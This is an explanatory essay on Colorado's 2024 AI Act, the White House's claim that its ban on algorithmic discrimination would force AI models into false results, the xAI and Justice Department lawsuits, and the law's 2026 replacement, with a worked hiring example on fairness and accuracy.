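# The White House claim that Colorado's AI Act forces false results

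## What Colorado's law required and why the state first delayed it, May 2024 to August 2025

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Act) was the first broad U.S. state law on the use of artificial intelligence in decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing and the like. In December 2025 President Donald Trump claimed in an executive order (the December order) that the 2024 Act's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to produce false results. He also cited the law as a reason for a single national policy, according to Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025). By then Colorado's governor and attorney general had long criticized the law, mostly on other grounds, and the legislature had already postponed it once.

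### What counted as discrimination

The Act's central term draws on two ideas from American discrimination law. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it to. Suppose an employer uses software to screen applications from 100 men and 100 women. If the software marks applicants down for being women, that is disparate treatment. Suppose instead that it rejects anyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history. If 60 of the men but only 35 of the women pass, because more of the women had left work to raise children, that is disparate impact.

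A gap like that is not automatically illegal. Federal employment law has recognized disparate impact since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, but an employer can defend a practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A rejected applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful practice with a smaller disparate impact.

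The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which the use of an AI system resulted in "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors an individual or group of individuals" because of a protected trait. The protected traits included age, race, sex, reproductive health and limited proficiency in English. The word "unlawful" most naturally limits the definition to treatment or impact that some law already forbids, so a difference in outcomes between two groups would not be enough on its own. But the definition did not specify which law had to make an impact unlawful, and companies preparing for the Act had no court decisions or state rules to settle the question.

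Besides private clubs, the Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded two uses of high-risk AI. A company could use a system solely for self-testing to find, reduce or prevent discrimination. It could also use one solely for "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". An employer that used AI only to find more candidates from an under-represented group would therefore not have committed algorithmic discrimination, though the Act did not affect any claim under other laws.

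### Whom the Act covered and what they had to do

The Act's duties applied to developers, who build or substantially modify AI systems, and to deployers, who use high-risk ones. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision had a material effect on a Colorado resident's access to, or the cost or terms of, education, employment, credit, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Spreadsheets, spam filters, spell-checkers, and chatbots that answer questions under a usage policy against discriminatory or harmful content were not high-risk unless someone used them for such a decision. Trump's later accusation could therefore apply to fewer systems. When a chatbot answered a question about history or crime statistics, the Act required only that the company tell people they were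 dealing with AI, where that was not obvious.

A developer of a high-risk system had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It also had to give deployers documentation that summarized the training data, described the system's known limitations, and explained how the developer had tested the system and what it had done to reduce the risk of discrimination. It had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If the developer learned from its own testing or a credible report from a deployer that a system had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to inform the attorney general and all known deployers. The Act did not require developers to include trade secrets in these disclosures.

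Deployers owed the same reasonable care, and they carried the heavier routine:

- a risk-management program, judged against a recognized standard such as the framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology;
- an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days of any substantial modification of the system;
- a notice to each consumer before the decision and, if it went against them, the reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible;
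- a report to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused algorithmic discrimination.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the program and the assessments if they met certain conditions, including not training the system on their own data. The law treated banks and insurers as compliant if they were already subject to comparable rules.

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act; consumers could not sue under it. A violation counted as a deceptive trade practice under Colorado's consumer-protection law. The Act did not specify a fine, but The Colorado Sun (2025) put it at up to $20,000 per violation. In any enforcement action, a developer or deployer that had met its listed duties was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. A company also had a defense if it found and cured a violation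 through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. Another clause provided that the Act imposed no obligation that would adversely affect freedom of speech.

These duties required a company to look for discrimination, take steps against it, and report what it found to the only official who could take it to court. That put indirect pressure on the company, but none of the duties set a target approval rate for any group or required a change to a particular output.

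### Objections at home, and the case for the law

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill on May 17, 2024, but criticized it in a signing statement quoted in Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024). He wrote that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, while this one regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He asked the legislature to reexamine that approach before the law took effect.

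Polis overstated how new the law was. Employment law had imposed liability for unintended impact for half a century, and the act's definition of discrimination covered only unlawful impact. The new element was the duty to look for the risk in advance and document it. Logan Cerkovnik, who runs the Denver company Thumper.ai, described this change more accurately when he asked Colorado Newsline whether the state was shifting "from actual discrimination to the risk of discrimination before it happens".

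The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that Polis also worried about the law's effect on innovation and disliked a patchwork of state rules. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, complained to him that the definition of AI could describe all software. It added that consumers could not know whether an algorithm had discriminated, so they would appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse". These complaints about liability and cost differ from the charge that the law would make AI outputs untrue.

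The law's supporters said it addressed harms that were already happening. Consumer advocates pointed to background checks, résumé screening and car-insurance premiums, and many wanted a stronger law. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told The Colorado Sun that the enforcement was very weak and the small-business exemption far too broad, but that the bill was as good as he could hope for. Workday, which makes human-resources software, also welcomed the bill. *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law*, a press release from Manny for Colorado, the campaign of Representative Manny Rutinel, one of the bill's sponsors, warned that hidden algorithms could carry the racism and sexism of the past into the future and attributed praise for the law to Attorney General Phil Weiser.

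On June 13, 2024, Weiser joined Polis and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, the bill's lead sponsor, in an open letter promising to revise the law. They proposed to narrow the definition of AI to the most high-risk systems and to put the burden on developers instead of small companies using software they had bought. They also wanted to replace advance disclosure with investigations by the attorney general after the fact, and they were open to a delay. The letter did not propose changing the definition of algorithmic discrimination, which had troubled Polis a month earlier.

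A state task force worked on changes for months without reaching a deal that could pass. Senate Bill 25-318 followed in spring 2025 but failed in May. According to the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, the bill would have narrowed the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination, exempted small firms, cut some reporting duties and delayed the law until 2027.

On May 5, 2025, Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor and several Democratic members of Congress asked legislators to delay the law until January 2027. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), given the same day, Weiser argued that impact assessments could be costly and belonged with developers, and that policing so many deployers would be "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department. By August 5 he was telling an industry audience that the law was "really problematic, it needs to be fixed",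 as Broadband Breakfast reported in *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025). He had already used the word "problematic" about the law in his May testimony, though the law firm Clark Hill called his August remarks a notable shift.

In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Polis backed a federal pause, though his office would have preferred a shorter one. His spokeswoman said he supported "pre-empting state law for several years to give Congress time" to write national protections, according to KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025). (Preemption means that federal law displaces state law.) Weiser co-led a letter from 40 attorneys general opposing the moratorium, which Congress dropped from the final bill. Polis had therefore wanted state AI laws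 set aside seven months before Trump singled out Colorado in December 2025, but by an act of Congress and with federal consumer protections to follow.

### How a rewrite became a delay

The tax changes in the federal budget bill, which Trump signed into law on July 4, 2025, left a gap of about $750 million in Colorado's budget, according to The Colorado Sun. Polis called legislators back in August to fill it, which also let him put the AI law on the agenda. He had said in May that he would not recall them for the AI law alone but would add it to any session called for other business. His order for the session cited "widespread agreement that changes need to be made" to lower the law's costs for government and business, according to Axios' *Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session* (2025). About 200 business leaders had also written to him with concerns about the law.

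Rodriguez told Axios that he did not want to debate AI in the special session, but he brought a bill anyway. As introduced, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) would have replaced the whole 2024 Act, including its ban on "algorithmic discrimination", the phrase that Trump attacked in December. The bill would have required disclosures to people affected by an algorithmic decision and a procedure for correcting their data. It relied on existing law to prohibit discrimination, and would have made developers and deployers jointly liable when the use of a system broke any law.

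Industry disliked this version too. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), a national trade group, objected that companies probably could not comply with the draft's requirement to disclose the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced a decision. It asked for a delay until 2027.

On Sunday, August 24, Rodriguez believed he had a deal. Wilson reported for Colorado Newsline, in *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law*, that it would have simplified the disclosures, let consumers correct information about themselves and changed how developers and deployers shared liability. The deal had collapsed by Monday morning. Rodriguez cut his bill down to one change, moving the law's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The House first voted for October 1, then accepted June 30 by 48 votes to 14, and the Senate passed the bill 29 to 3. The bill kept its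 original title, which included the phrase "increase transparency for algorithmic systems". Polis signed it on August 28.

Rodriguez blamed the tech industry, which he said had decided overnight that it would rather return to the 2024 law than accept the compromise. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the original Act, took her name off the bill and voted against the delay, saying the big companies "do not want any liability". Both had reason to blame others, since their own negotiations had failed. But the industry's account differs from theirs mainly in tone. Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance, another trade group, said the deal "fell short" and Colorado could now write clearer rules. Representative William Lindstedt, a Democrat who had run a rival, more moderate bill, and Polis's office were both glad of the extra time.

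None of the officials in The Colorado Sun's and Wilson's accounts of the session gave federal AI policy as a reason for the delay. They cited cost, liability and a deal that collapsed. Washington did contribute to the delay, but unintentionally, through the budget shortfall. Polis said he would not have called the session without it. Legislators would then have returned in January, with only weeks left before February 1.

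The delay also left the law's terms without an official interpretation. In a September 30 speech, *Towards Effective AI Governance* (Colorado Attorney General's Office, 2025), Weiser said his department would not write rules under the Act until the 2026 legislative session ended, because legislators might make them obsolete within weeks.

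## The December 2025 order and whether the law would have forced false results

The charge of "false results" combined two complaints that the Trump administration had made separately earlier in 2025. Officials had said that disparate-impact law pushes businesses to make decisions based on race, and that progressive ideology makes AI models less accurate.

### How the accusation took shape

Trump made the complaint about race on April 23, 2025, in the White House's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), an executive order against disparate-impact liability. He wrote that such liability all but requires businesses to "consider race and engage in racial balancing" to avoid ruinous lawsuits. The order, which did not mention AI, told agencies to give enforcement of this liability low priority and asked the attorney general to determine whether federal law preempts state laws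 that impose it.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. David Sacks, the president's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had backed the moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

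The complaint about truth came three weeks later, when Trump wrote in his order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025) that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes". His main example was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. The order covered only the large language models that federal agencies buy, and Trump said in it that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

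Sacks made both complaints about Colorado that autumn. On the *All-In* podcast, he said the only way he could see for developers to comply was "to build in a new DEI layer" that would block outputs with a disparate impact, MeriTalk reported. In December he told a Fox interviewer that Colorado had made any disparate impact from an AI model illegal, and that the developer was liable along with the business using it, according to Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*. He overstated the ban, which covered only unlawful disparate impact. He was more accurate about developers, who did have their own duties but were not automatically liable for every customer's decision.

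By November 20 the accusation was in a leaked draft of an executive order. Macias (2025), in *Trump administration eyes sweeping federal power over AI, draft order shows*, described the draft as six pages long and marked predecisional. Its sentence on Colorado was harsher than the final order's because it also suggested the law might make models "embed DEI in their programming".

### What Trump ordered, and how Colorado responded

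Trump signed the final version, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11. He wrote that state laws increasingly require companies to build ideological bias into models. His example was a new Colorado law banning "algorithmic discrimination", which he wrote "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups, a phrase he quoted from the statute.

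In the order, Trump claimed only that the law "may even force" false results, and he named no system, result or mechanism. He also left out the first word of the Act's phrase "unlawful differential treatment or impact". Without "unlawful", the law appears to forbid every gap between groups.

Two of Trump's instructions dealt expressly with state laws that make AI models alter their "truthful outputs", a phrase he did not define. He gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, which had to include any laws of that kind. He gave the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts such laws. Other instructions were broader but could affect the same laws. A new Justice Department task force would sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department would deny listed states part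 of their federal broadband money, and every agency would consider similar conditions on its own discretionary grants. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national AI disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

None of this suspended Colorado's law, because a president cannot override a state statute by executive order. ZwillGen, in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), advised companies to keep complying with state laws until Congress or a court intervened. Sacks also said "This E.O. is not the preemption itself" in a radio interview, Hugh Hewitt's *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI* (2025). He expected the administration's best arguments in court to rest on the First Amendment and interstate commerce, and he did not mention false results.

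Before Trump signed the order, Weiser called the draft's threat to withhold money unlawful and wrote that if the administration adopted it, "we will again turn to the courts" (*Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*). After the signing, he said the state would challenge the order, according to KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025). He was defending Colorado's right to legislate more than the law itself. He conceded in the letter that the Act had "much room for improvement", and he favored a strong federal framework that would preempt state rules in most areas.

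Polis blamed Congress for its inaction and put his hopes in a working group he had already convened to draft a replacement. Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025) reported that the group wanted a new bill partly to avoid losing the broadband money. The federal threat had become one reason for a rewrite that state leaders already wanted, though perhaps a minor one. Two months later, Loren Furman, who heads the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and represented industry in the group, said she had not seen "a lot of attention paid" to the order, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order*. Rodriguez, the Act's lead sponsor, called the president's mention of his bill "a feather in my cap, I guess".

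These first responses were about money and presidential power. None of Colorado's leaders addressed whether the law would have made an AI system produce false results.

### What can be false

An AI system used in hiring or lending may make factual claims that are either true or false, such as that an applicant worked as a nurse for five years.

An AI system may also predict a probability, such as a 70% chance that a borrower will repay. Testing that prediction requires the outcomes of many borrowers, because either repayment or default by one borrower is consistent with it. If about 70 of every 100 borrowers given that prediction repay, it is accurate in the sense statisticians call "calibrated." If only 60 do, it is too high.

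Finally, the system may recommend or select someone. A selection can be unwise, unfair or illegal, but it cannot be false, because it is not a claim. An employer can therefore change its rule for choosing whom to interview without saying anything false about the applicants.

The Act dealt mainly with selections and the scores behind them. It did not cover most chatbot answers, so Trump's earlier example of Vikings with the wrong race or sex has little bearing on it. ZwillGen's lawyers dispute the idea of "truthful outputs" altogether. They point out that models make things up, and that developers train nearly all leading models further to shape their answers, so there is no original, truthful output for a state to alter. That is a good reply to anyone who treats a model's unadjusted answer as the truth, but it does not refute the accusation, because a developer can still make a well-calibrated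 score worse.

### A worked example

Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to an employer with 80 openings. A model estimates each applicant's chance of doing well in the job. The employer hires the 80 with the highest scores, 50 from group A and 30 from group B, and 64 of the 80 do well.

Group B's selection rate is 30% and group A's is 50%, a ratio of 0.6. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

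The employer could narrow the gap in three ways:

| Approach | Picked from A | Picked from B | Ratio | Number who do well | Predictions still accurate? | Treats people by group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 64 | Yes | No |
| (a) Inflate group B's scores | 44 | 36 | 0.82 | about 63 | No | Yes |
| (b) Lower cutoff for group B | 44 | 36 | 0.82 | about 63 | Yes | Yes |
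| (c) Different model | 44 | 36 | 0.82 | 64 | Yes | No |

Inflating scores does produce false results. If the employer adds ten points to every score in group B, an applicant with a 55% chance of doing well appears to have a 65% chance. Lowering the cutoff for group B by ten points instead selects the same 80 people without changing any scores. Its fault is that two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because of their group.

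Both methods slightly lower the number of successes the employer can expect. If the six group A applicants who lose their places had a 65% chance of doing well on average, and the six from group B who replace them had a 55% chance, the expected number of successes falls from 64 to 63.4.

The different model might drop a penalty for gaps in work history and rely instead on a test of the skills the job needs. Some applicants would score higher than before and others lower, but neither model has to be false. They use different evidence, and both can accurately predict how many people with a given score succeed.

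The federal Civil Rights Act of 1991 already prohibits adjusting scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results of employment tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, according to a Portland State University course outline, *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*. That ban does not cover lending or housing, or traits such as age and limited English, though other laws restrict unequal treatment there. The 2024 Act would not have overridden any of these laws. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination also covered unlawful differential treatment, so an employer that illegally used a lower cutoff for one race would have been committing it.

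Under ordinary disparate-impact law, the employer in the example could lose a lawsuit for refusing to use the different model. If no such model existed, the employer could defend the original one as a business necessity. The law therefore puts the most pressure on employers who can shrink the gap without losing accuracy. The 2024 Act would have worked the same way if "unlawful" had its natural meaning there.

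### How often a better model exists

Many models can perform a task about equally well while making different mistakes, which computer scientists call "model multiplicity." One hiring model may underrate people with career breaks, while another may underrate people who have changed jobs often. If career breaks are more common in one group, the two models will select different shares of that group even though they are about equally accurate overall.

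A company is unlikely to find the fairest of these models by chance. In 2025, Gordon Dai and colleagues developed methods for sampling models with nearly equal accuracy and identifying those with the smallest disparities. They concluded that developers need to search for such models deliberately.

Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas examined the limits of that search in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, also from 2025. They argued that a fair comparison needs data the developer has held back, because a model may look fair and accurate on the data used to build it and then do worse on new applicants. The three also found mathematical and computational limits on a company's ability to search, but judged them weak in a formal sense. They concluded that no purely numerical test can define a less discriminatory alternative, and that the law will need a standard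 of reasonableness. Neither paper establishes how often a real employer or lender would find such an alternative.

Evidence from working systems is encouraging but only partly fits the example. In 2021 Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani studied models that help allocate scarce public services in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. They substantially reduced disparities in every setting with a negligible loss of accuracy. But they did so by setting different score thresholds for different groups, which federal law forbids in employment tests. Their result therefore doesn't show that a company can always reduce disparities without treating people by group.

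Equalizing rates across groups sometimes makes decisions considerably worse. In 2017, Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records from Broward County, Florida, to compare rules for detaining defendants before trial. They estimated that equalizing detention rates across racial groups would increase violent crime by released defendants by about 9%, compared with a single risk cutoff that detained the same number of people. The Act was not aimed at bail decisions, but an employer or lender can face the same tradeoff. If a model already uses all the relevant information well, and the groups differ in the outcome it predicts, equalizing selection rates means passing over some people with better prospects than some of those selected. The selections get worse, but the predictions stay as accurate as they were unless someone alters them.

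In other cases a correction makes the predictions truer. A model learns from labels, the past outcomes that its developer treats as correct answers, and these may be a poor measure of what the developer cares about. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that American health systems were choosing patients for extra care with an algorithm that predicted how much patients would cost, not how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm ranked Black patients too low. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined cost with health, the bias fell by 84%.

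The same problem can arise in hiring. If supervisors have rated women below men for equal work, a model trained on those ratings will be good at predicting the ratings but bad at predicting how well people work. The employer can't know this without an independent measure of the work, and adjusting the scores without one is a guess that could make accurate scores worse.

### The pressure of liability

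The administration's best reply is that companies respond to risk as well as to the text of a statute. A selection rate is easy to calculate, while proving that a model is necessary to the business is slow and expensive. The Act's annual assessments, reports to the attorney general and penalties would have added to the pressure. A cautious company might decide it was safest to make selection rates match across groups by whatever means.

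The Act set no quotas, although The American Conservative published a stronger version of this argument claiming that the law amounts to a system of racial quotas. *Disparate Impact Under Fire*, from Potomac Law, points out that employers can win disparate-impact cases by showing business necessity, so Trump's April order is also wrong to describe this liability as a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination.

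The weaker claim, that liability creates pressure, has historical support. In the 1980s the US Employment Service ranked job seekers on an aptitude test by comparing them only with others in their own racial or ethnic group. A committee of the National Academies recommended that score adjustments continue in some form. Congress banned the practice in 1991, in the same law that wrote disparate-impact liability into the statute. Congress evidently thought that employers could comply with both.

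The administration now rejects that compromise. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the federal guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. The federal personnel agency, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules, saying they encourage race-conscious decisions.

The constitutional argument could eventually threaten even the choice of a different model. Banks et al. (2026), who defend disparate-impact law, warn that the Supreme Court's colorblind reading of the Constitution might invalidate laws that merely permit a response to unequal results from AI. Existing precedent is less strict. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the court ruled that New Haven could not discard the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of the candidates' race without strong evidence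 that it would otherwise be liable. It also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that every group has a fair opportunity. An employer that compares models before scoring applicants has a stronger legal position than one that changes the results afterward.

Colorado replaced the Act before it took effect, so nobody can observe how companies would have behaved under it. Fear of liability supports Trump's April complaint about race better than his December complaint about truth. A company determined to equalize its selection rates across groups would gain nothing by falsifying scores, because it could select the same people by lowering the cutoff and still trust its predictions.

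## The lawsuit and the repeal, October 2025 to May 2026

Polis had already started the rewrite that ended the 2024 Act when Trump signed the December order. In October 2025 he convened a working group of AI developers, organizations that use AI, and labor and advocacy groups. Its first meeting was set for October 16, according to The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado’s AI regulations* (2025). That was eight weeks before the order. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce had proposed a similar group in August, with a mediator to oversee it.

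The state's previous task force had 26 members, including lobbyists and four legislators. The Gazette (2025) reported that Polis limited the new one to 19 members, plus two non-voting members, and left out lobbyists and legislators. He told members to look at other states' laws, including California's, and to consider enforcement together with the duties of developers and deployers. Furman, the Chamber's president, called enforcement the main sticking point.

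### A draft in Denver, a task force in Washington

In January 2026, the Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force that Trump had ordered, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Challenge to Colorado AI Law* (2026). Colorado's legislature began its annual session the same month, and the working group began meeting more often. Its members focused on liability, appeals and several definitions, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026).

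On March 17 Polis announced that the group had agreed unanimously on a replacement. The draft dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026) reported that the draft also removed the 2024 Act's audit requirements and relied mainly on notices to consumers. Three days later the White House again asked Congress for a single national AI law. Congress had not passed one, so no federal AI statute could preempt Colorado's.

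### xAI's complaint

On April 9 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court in Denver to stop him from enforcing the 2024 Act. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) acknowledged that the March draft would remove the duty the company was challenging. But no legislator had introduced the draft yet, and the Act was due to take effect on June 30.

xAI made six claims on four constitutional grounds:

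- **First Amendment (two claims).** xAI argued that its choices in training its Grok model are protected speech, and that the Act would force it to change them. It also objected that the required disclosures would make it speak on a controversial subject.
- **Commerce Clause (two claims).** The Act applied to decisions about Colorado residents wherever they were. xAI gave the example of a Coloradan who visits a clinic in another state that uses Grok for a medical decision. It also argued that the burden on interstate commerce far outweighed any local benefit.
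- **Due Process Clause.** xAI called the Act's main terms too vague to follow. It asked, for instance, whether "historical discrimination" included the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the nineteenth century.
- **Equal Protection Clause.** xAI argued that the Act forbade some discrimination while favoring discrimination meant to increase diversity.

The vagueness claim had some basis, since Weiser had put off writing rules and no court had interpreted the Act.

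xAI also supplied the mechanism that was missing from Trump's accusation of false results. It described Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" and argued that reasonable care against discrimination would require it to retrain the model, re-weight its training data or add guardrails. Users would then lose "statistically accurate explanations" and candid analyses that might lead to worse outcomes for protected groups. Colorado, in xAI's account, would be making developers replace truth with "progressive ideology".

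That argument holds only if every precaution changes the model and makes it less truthful. But a developer could also take precautions that leave the model unchanged, such as testing it, documenting its weaknesses and warning customers against unsuitable uses. And as the hiring example showed, a different model can narrow a gap between groups without being less accurate.

xAI's evidence of ideological distortion came from its competitors' chatbots. It cited Google's images of popes and Vikings, answers about gun bans, and a question about whether to walk or drive to a gas station 100 feet away to get gas for a car. The other chatbots answered "Walk", which leaves the car at home, and xAI suggested that they had an "eco-bias". A plain reasoning error explains that answer at least as well. None of these examples involved a decision about anyone's job, loan or housing.

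xAI could also win its free-speech claims without proving that Grok was right or that Colorado would make any true answer false. It argued that developers make value judgments at every stage, and gave the hypothetical example of a developer from Oklahoma City who trains a model to prefer the city's basketball star to Denver's Nikola Jokić. If such choices are protected speech, they are protected whether or not the resulting answers are true.

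xAI's terms of service also weaken its argument about truth. The consumer terms forbid customers to use Grok for high-stakes automated decisions about people, including those on credit, jobs and housing, but the enterprise terms contain no express ban. The Act's main duties would therefore have mattered mostly for the business products, while xAI's complaints about political correctness were mostly about what chatbots tell the public.

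xAI was more persuasive about the Act's breadth. The Act counted any AI-generated content used as a basis for a consequential decision as a substantial factor in it. On xAI's reading, a judge who had an AI system list clerkship applicants' schools and grades in a spreadsheet would be using high-risk AI, though the list added no judgment of its own.

### The Justice Department's two counts

On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the suit. It had never intervened in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. Axios asked whether the case was part of the Task Force's work and got no immediate reply.

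Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let the department intervene the same day. In an order listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, he explained that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States a right to intervene in equal-protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important to the public. The department used that right to bring its own equal-protection complaint. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg summarized the department's theory as "compelling and authorizing discrimination", which corresponds to the complaint's two counts.

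In count one, the department argued that the Act compelled companies to discriminate. Deployers had to monitor their systems' results, assess the risk of unlawful treatment and correct it before any court had found anything unlawful. The department argued that results would inevitably differ between groups, and that companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems until the differences disappeared. In a passage quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it said that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". On this theory, an employer in the earlier hiring example that selected 50% of one group and 30% of another would feel forced to close the gap by treating applicants differently by group.

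The argument is weakest where it depends on reading "unlawful" treatment as any difference at all. If "unlawful" had its ordinary meaning in the Act's definition, an employer could have kept a difference it could justify, and setting a lower cutoff for one race would itself have been illegal.

The department was right that companies would have had to judge what was lawful before a court did. But employers already do that under federal employment law. If having to make that judgment were enough to make a law unconstitutional, much of disparate-impact law would be unconstitutional too.

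Count two challenged the law's exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department argued that Colorado had authorized such discrimination by exempting it. xAI made the same argument and described the exemption as a safe harbor for any developer that altered its model for those purposes.

The exemption was narrower than that. It applied to offering, licensing or using a system for the "sole purpose" of "expanding" a pool of applicants, customers or participants. A general-purpose model such as Grok has many purposes, and a program that ranks existing applicants does not expand the pool. xAI quoted the words "sole purpose" late in its complaint but left them out when it introduced the exemption.

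Still, the exemption's wording was open to dispute. A lender might have argued that approving more borrowers from one group expanded its "customer pool". "Authorized" is too strong, because the exemption would not have protected the lender from other discrimination laws. But a court could have asked why a state should excuse unequal treatment for one purpose and punish it for others.

The accusation of false results persisted mainly in the publicity. In the Justice Department (2026) press release, Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate said laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results or promote ideological bias". Trump had written only that the law "may even force" models to produce false results. Sacks posted that models should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI", Axios reported.

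In its complaint, the department alleged that the Act put demographic characteristics ahead of "accurate and merit-based outputs", according to The Colorado Sun. But neither count required the court to find that any output was false. The department also did not argue that federal law preempted the Act.

Colorado offered no public rebuttal. Weiser's spokesman said the office would "do our talking in our court papers", according to the Miami Herald (2026), but Weiser had not filed an answer to either complaint when the legislature repealed the Act.

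### What the court ordered

Also on April 24, Weiser and xAI filed a joint motion to suspend the case and temporarily stay enforcement. The Justice Department then submitted its own version, which Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted on April 27. His order is in the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

Chung ordered Weiser not to investigate or start enforcement actions over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. The order covers the 2024 Act and any replacement passed in the same session, and its wording does not limit the protection to xAI. The company must make its request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. All other deadlines in the case are on hold until the court rules on the request.

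Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, called this order a temporary restraining order. Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) reported that Weiser had agreed to suspend enforcement. Newsline's account is closer because the order, though it binds Weiser, put into effect a pause he had already accepted. Chung cited cost and efficiency as his reasons and did not find that the Act was probably unconstitutional.

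The April order postponed only enforcement and did not suspend the law itself. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says that xAI's suit could delay the replacement's effective date.

### What replaced the 2024 Act

Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 Act) on May 1, four days after Chung's order and less than two weeks before the session ended. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 on May 7 and the House 57 to 6 on May 9, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Senate accepted the House's amendments on May 12, again 34 to 1, and Polis signed the bill on May 14.

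The 2026 Act removed the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments. It also removed the definition of algorithmic discrimination, and with it the diversity exemption. Both provisions that the Justice Department had attacked were therefore gone. The privacy group EPIC said the changes might make some or all of the claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide on them.

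The new law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. From January 1, 2027, companies have these main duties:

- **Documentation.** Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data trained it, what its known limits are and how to use and review it.
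- **Notice.** Deployers must tell people that they use the technology in such decisions. A prominent public notice is enough.
- **Explanation.** Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must describe in plain language the decision and the technology's role in it.
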